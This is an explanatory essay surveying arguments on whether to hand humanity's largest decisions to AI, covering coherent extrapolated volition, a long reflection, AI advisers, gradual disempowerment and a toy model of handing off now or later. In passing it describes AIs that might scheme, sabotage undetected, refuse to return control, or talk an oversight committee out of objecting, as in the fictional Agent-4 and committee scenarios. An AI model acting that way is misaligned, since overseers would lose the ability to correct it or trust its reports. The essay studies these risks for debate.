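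Yudkowsky later became more cautious about when to build an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Arbital presents CEV as too complicated a goal for anyone's first superintelligence. On this view, developers should first build an AI for limited tasks and use it to escape immediate danger. They might then agree on CEV as the goal for a second AI, which should not intervene where people's wishes differ, as with pizza toppings.

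In 2023 Yudkowsky added a problem noticed by Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom had suggested that delegates for conflicting moral views could bargain as in a parliament. In his original version, each side would have a chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Suppose 99% of people would create a good future, worth 1 point to the majority, and 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 points to the majority. If the talks fail, the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 points. That is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating hell.

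Yudkowsky agreed that bargaining must not start from there. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. He thought it was probably a mistake for people at their present level of intelligence to try it at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

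## Handing the largest decisions to AI or reflecting first

Yudkowsky came to doubt that people are clever enough to build a machine that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Someone who shares this doubt might want wiser minds to take over, or might want humanity to put off permanent decisions until it is wiser. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay at Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues for the first option, a hand-off in which AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. The essay is about whether this should ever happen, not when, and he wouldn't give such power to today's models.

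### The case for a hand-off

He has three reasons to expect better decisions from AI. Developers can aim directly at making AI virtuous, as he thinks they can at making it good at philosophy. AI systems will probably become far more intelligent than people. They will also think faster, which could matter if a new technology created a threat that people had no time to discuss.

He wants these AIs to keep revising their values in response to moral arguments because, like Yudkowsky, he thinks today's values may contain serious mistakes. A civilisation that spreads through space could lose enormous value through such mistakes, because plausible moral theories differ on what it should build there.

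Two theories about the value of populations show how far apart the answers can be. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, say 10 points. Suppose one world has 1,000 people with 5 points each and another has 100 people with 40 points each. Under totalism, the worlds score 5,000 and 4,000, so the larger population is better. A critical-level theory subtracts 10 points per person, which gives −5,000 and 3,000, so the smaller population is better. If a civilisation filled the galaxy with worlds of the first kind, the result would be wonderful under totalism and terrible under the critical-level theory.

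If there is a moral truth, Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective superintelligent AIs to find it and act on it. If there isn't, he wants them to work out a compromise between the theories people would hold after reflection, as if each theory had seats in a parliament. He guesses that the compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that a world nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, which would put the unsteered world below 1% of the best. Someone who thinks a flourishing Earth would already achieve most of what matters has much less to gain from handing decisions to AI than someone who thinks value keeps growing with the number of happy minds.

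He compares four ways the distant future could go.

| Future | His view |
|---|---|
| People stay in charge, perhaps with AI advice | Hard to sustain once AI is far more capable, and human values would drift anyway |
| AI preserves something like present values | Makes present mistakes permanent, as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed everyone's values |
| AI gains control and nobody guides its values | The values that spread most easily win, whether or not they are good |
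| Reflective AI gains control | The best hope for a very good future |

He does want a period in which AIs advise and people decide, but he compares human control after that period to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He also expects people to reject good advice when they dislike it. If AIs told them that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, most would probably carry on as before.

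The chess comparison leaves out that people know Carlsen is better because he wins games. No similar record could show that an AI is right about wild animals. If people would reject unwelcome advice from AIs, it is also harder to see why they would hand power to AIs that might act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values may differ from theirs. He also imagines rival groups agreeing to a hand-off because each expects the AIs to take its side. But if the groups' aims conflict, at least one would be agreeing because of a mistake.

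### Conditions and objections

He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and stable enough that only good reasons change their minds. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and have a record of deciding well when the stakes were lower, such as when running a company.

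The condition about philosophy is especially hard to check. A company's accounts can show that an AI runs the company well, but they provide little evidence about whether the AI should fill a galaxy with people. He calls success on this condition "reasonably likely, though not guaranteed", and suggests surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks.

A hand-off would also deprive most people of a say in the largest decisions. He first replies that digital minds could eventually vastly outnumber people, so human rule might disenfranchise far more beings than a hand-off would. Giving those minds the vote could itself amount to a hand-off, because they would win every election. He also suggests that people could keep the solar system and leave distant galaxies to the AIs. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable mainly because of the decisions it produces.

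A reader commenting at Forethought objected that if digital minds could vote, powerful people could mass-produce digital voters who shared their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that his proposal excludes such AIs because they wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had power, and then rewrite them. The essay suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree before acting, which would protect people only if nobody could tamper with all the AIs.

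People might also hate what the AIs decided. Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone who would refuse a drink if she knew it was poisoned has a reason to refuse it even if she doesn't know. He argues that people likewise have a reason to pursue whatever they would care about after ideal reflection. A reader asked an AI to critique the essay, and in the response, posted under the essay, the AI points out that the comparison is weak because learning about the poison helps the drinker stay alive, which she already wanted, whereas moral reflection may change what she wants.

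His better reply is that values will change over thousands of years unless somebody fixes them in place, so future values will probably be unfamiliar whether or not people hand the largest decisions to AI. Moral reasoning then seems a better guide than whatever values happen to spread. This reply is less persuasive for the next century, when people could still keep much of what they value now.

### Reflecting before acting

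The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill also fear making today's moral mistakes permanent, but they want humanity to take its time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides the future into three stages. Humanity first has to survive a dangerous period that began with nuclear weapons in 1945, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Once humanity is safe, it should spend a long time working out what is valuable, a stage Ord calls the long reflection. It should start reshaping the universe only after that.

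*Long reflection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates of how long such a period of reflection might last. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. MacAskill has also imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on questions of value. In a future lasting a billion years, those 10,000 years would be equivalent to about seven hours in a life of 80 years.

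Humanity would almost certainly not survive such a long pause at the present level of risk. If each century had a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80 million. Ord and MacAskill therefore want humanity to reduce existential risk to almost nothing before the reflection begins.

MacAskill expects the reflection to involve experiment as well as discussion. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he wants societies to try different ways of living and people to move fairly freely between them, since migration gives some evidence about which societies are better. AIs could supply arguments, but he has said that telling them to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would leave the judgements to people, or transfer them to AI very gradually. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin,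 he also argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because people don't yet know enough to choose one.

Critics doubt that humanity could reach a long reflection without first making the decisions it is supposed to reflect on. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government. The participants MacAskill describes might also have enhanced their own intelligence. Yet a long reflection ought to consider whether to take either step before people take it. *Long reflection* reports a similar objection, that reducing risk and keeping moral options open involve trade-offs throughout, so they can't be separate stages.

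A long pause would also be hard to enforce. If the first group to settle other star systems stood to gain a great deal, each group would have a reason to leave early, especially if it expected others to. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them. The economist Robin Hanson argues, in excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that ordinary choices add up to practically irreversible change within decades, so preventing such change for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war. He thinks people might then grow used to a static world and never end the reflection.

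This casts doubt on whether the reflection would be neutral. Someone who had always lived under a ban on leaving the solar system would have formed her views about space under that ban. Stocker points out that Aristotle defended slavery while living in a slave society, and that philosophers in a long reflection might likewise defend the arrangements that made their reflection possible. He also doubts that all good values fit together. Athens and Sparta, for example, pursued different goods that no single city could fully combine. If he is right, ten thousand years of argument might clarify the options without producing agreement on which to choose.

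The objections are strongest against a ban on all irreversible change. Humanity could instead forbid only a few actions, such as settling other star systems. This would need less policing and leave societies freer to change, though governments would still have to agree on what to forbid and enforce the ban.

### Advice before irreversible decisions

AI advisers could make an agreement easier to reach. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* (2026), Ben Goldhaber considers the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors and progress runs out of control. He imagines that everyone has an adviser with reliable methods for finding the truth, and that these methods are similar enough for people to trust one another's reasoning.

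If an intelligence explosion were dangerous, each person's adviser would say so. Each person would also expect others to hear much the same, since everyone would know that the others' advisers were equally good. Someone who had kept quiet because she thought she was alone in her worries would now expect support, and if she spoke up, she would encourage others. Goldhaber calls this a preference cascade and thinks it could stop a race to build superintelligence. He also imagines advisers helping governments understand their rivals' incentives and design equipment to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

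This would partly answer Stocker's objection about racing, because governments would have better grounds for trusting each other to wait. But shared methods can also spread mistakes, for example among ministries that all rely on the same AI model. Goldhaber himself raises other concerns, including flattery, bias from the companies that build the advisers, the difficulty of checking their advice, and the gradual disempowerment of the people they advise. He insists that developers must not decide the advisers' conclusions in advance.

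People may need to work on some questions before they rely on AI for advice this important. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) lists topics that even well-intentioned AIs might need to understand before making irreversible decisions, such as what counts as good philosophy, what makes a belief rational, how to act when some possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, and what to do when moral theories conflict. He argues that people can't leave all of this to later AIs, because the first AIs they trust will need suitable starting attitudes, and those attitudes will shape the AIs that follow.

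In one of his examples, an AI commits itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted, and defines "wisest" partly by its current rules for assigning probabilities. This commitment seems to leave room for the AI to grow wiser, but when the AI concludes years later that those rules were mistaken, it is still bound by them. The requirement from Bentham's Bulldog that AIs keep revising their values would therefore have to cover their methods of reasoning too.

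### Losing influence without deciding to

Both the hand-off and the long reflection assume that people will still be able to choose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this ability without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to surrender it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need human work and thought, and that need could disappear.

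In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, income would flow to the owners of AI systems, and businesses would have less reason to supply what former workers want. People could still be free to choose among cafés but have little to spend.

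Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has historically given them reasons to educate the public and share power with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil-rich states, some of which depend little on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. AI police and soldiers would also remove the risk of human ones refusing an order. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, so needing citizens' money isn't the only thing that keeps a government answerable to them, but Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

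Culture could change too. Harmful ideas have usually had some limit, because a movement that destroyed its followers eventually had no one left to carry it on. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but it would make citizens depend on a state that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their wealth to influence the state. Even someone who foresaw this might go along with it, since a firm that kept people in charge could lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

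It is uncertain how quickly this could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before AI could replace most human work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a good hand-off to AI might look much like gradual disempowerment, except that the AIs would be morally scrupulous instead of maximising profit. He expects specific moments when people could check their values, such as a decision to give AIs control of the legal system. But much of the transfer could happen before any such decision. A politician might still sign every law while relying on AI to propose it, draft it and explain what the existing law says.

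*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, separates two kinds of hand-off. People hand off decisions when AIs make them in practice, even if a person still approves each one. They hand off trust when the AIs could do them serious harm if they chose to. A programmer who can't spot a security hole in Claude's code has handed off some trust, although she may still decide what the program does. In one of the draft's fictional scenarios, an oversight committee has final legal authority over a group of superintelligent AIs, but the AIs make the decisions in practice. The committee has stopped objecting to their plans because every time it objected, they persuaded it that it was wrong.

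### Hand-off now or later

Whether to hand off decisions to AIs now or later depends partly on how likely the AIs are to have a serious undetected flaw. If this chance is *e*, a successful hand-off is worth 100 points, and an irreversible hand-off to flawed AIs is worth nothing, then handing off now is worth 100(1 − *e*) on average.

The alternative is to spend ten years testing the AIs, then hand off in a way that people can reverse. Assume that the tests halve the chance of an undetected flaw, and that if a flaw shows up later, people have a 50% chance of taking back control before it does lasting harm. The chance of permanent failure after the hand-off then falls to *e*/4. But there is also a chance, *d*, that people make some irreparable mistake during the ten years that the AIs would have prevented. The delayed hand-off is worth

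100(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/4)

Waiting is better as long as *d* is less than about three quarters of *e*. The table gives the results when *d* is 5%, along with the highest value of *d* at which waiting is still worthwhile.

| Chance of an undetected flaw now | Hand off now | Wait, then hand off reversibly | Break-even risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 85.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 80 | 90.3 | 16% |
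| 6% | 94 | 93.6 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 98 | 94.5 | 1.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show where supporters and opponents of a hand-off would have to disagree. Someone who thinks developers can't yet tell a virtuous AI from one that imitates virtue should choose a high value for *e* and wait, while someone who trusts the tests and fears human mistakes more should hand over decisions sooner. A very long wait is harder to justify while the world remains dangerous. If the risk of an irreparable human mistake were 0.5% a year, the total risk would be about 5% over ten years and about 39% over a century.

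The benefit of waiting also depends on what people learn. In the 20% case, if the tests revealed nothing and nobody could reverse the hand-off, waiting would reduce its value from 80 to 76. Learning nothing is a real possibility for moral questions, since ten more years of experiments might not show which theory of population ethics is right.

Bentham's Bulldog would make an early hand-off reversible too, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If people again had a 50% chance of taking back control, the value of handing off now would rise from 80 to 90, almost the value of waiting. But 50% may be far too optimistic. A law that lets people take back control works only if the AIs obey it or people can force them to, and AIs with a hidden flaw might be the least willing to obey. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human power can also become entrenched, so it isn't obviously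 safer to start with people in charge. He is right about that, but people have removed many human governments and have no experience of removing a superintelligent one.

Reversibility could also have a drawback. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. If people could take back control at any time, they might do so when the AIs made a decision that was right but unpopular. This would justify making a hand-off permanent only after people had become very confident in the AIs, so it offers little support for an irreversible one soon.

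### Delegation inside AI laboratories

AI companies could face both kinds of hand-off early, because they can use their current systems to build the next ones. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a fictional example set in September 2027, in which a company runs many thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4. The copies help secure the company's network and advise its leaders on strategy, and the company now wants them to design a more capable successor and give it the right goals. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it isn't, it and its successors could end up controlling the world.

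Developers can test whether a model could do such harm unnoticed. A reader commenting on the draft quoted Anthropic's conclusion that its model Claude Opus 4.6 probably couldn't carry out significant sabotage without it often becoming obvious. A company can delegate a lot of work to a model like that while trusting it only to a limited extent. But the conclusion covers only that model, and the company would have to repeat the tests for each more capable one.

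Decisions are harder to track than sabotage. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and a laboratory could do the same for its research decisions. It would need to record who chooses projects as well as who carries them out. Even then, people could formally set priorities and still lose influence. If AI systems ran most experiments and wrote up the results, people would choose next year's projects based largely on what those systems reported.

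The AI Futures Project expects most powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand off decisions too late, after human approval has come to mostly cause delay. One reader replied that handing off trust could be right even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. The draft allows for such cases and gives the example of an arms race about to turn into a world war.
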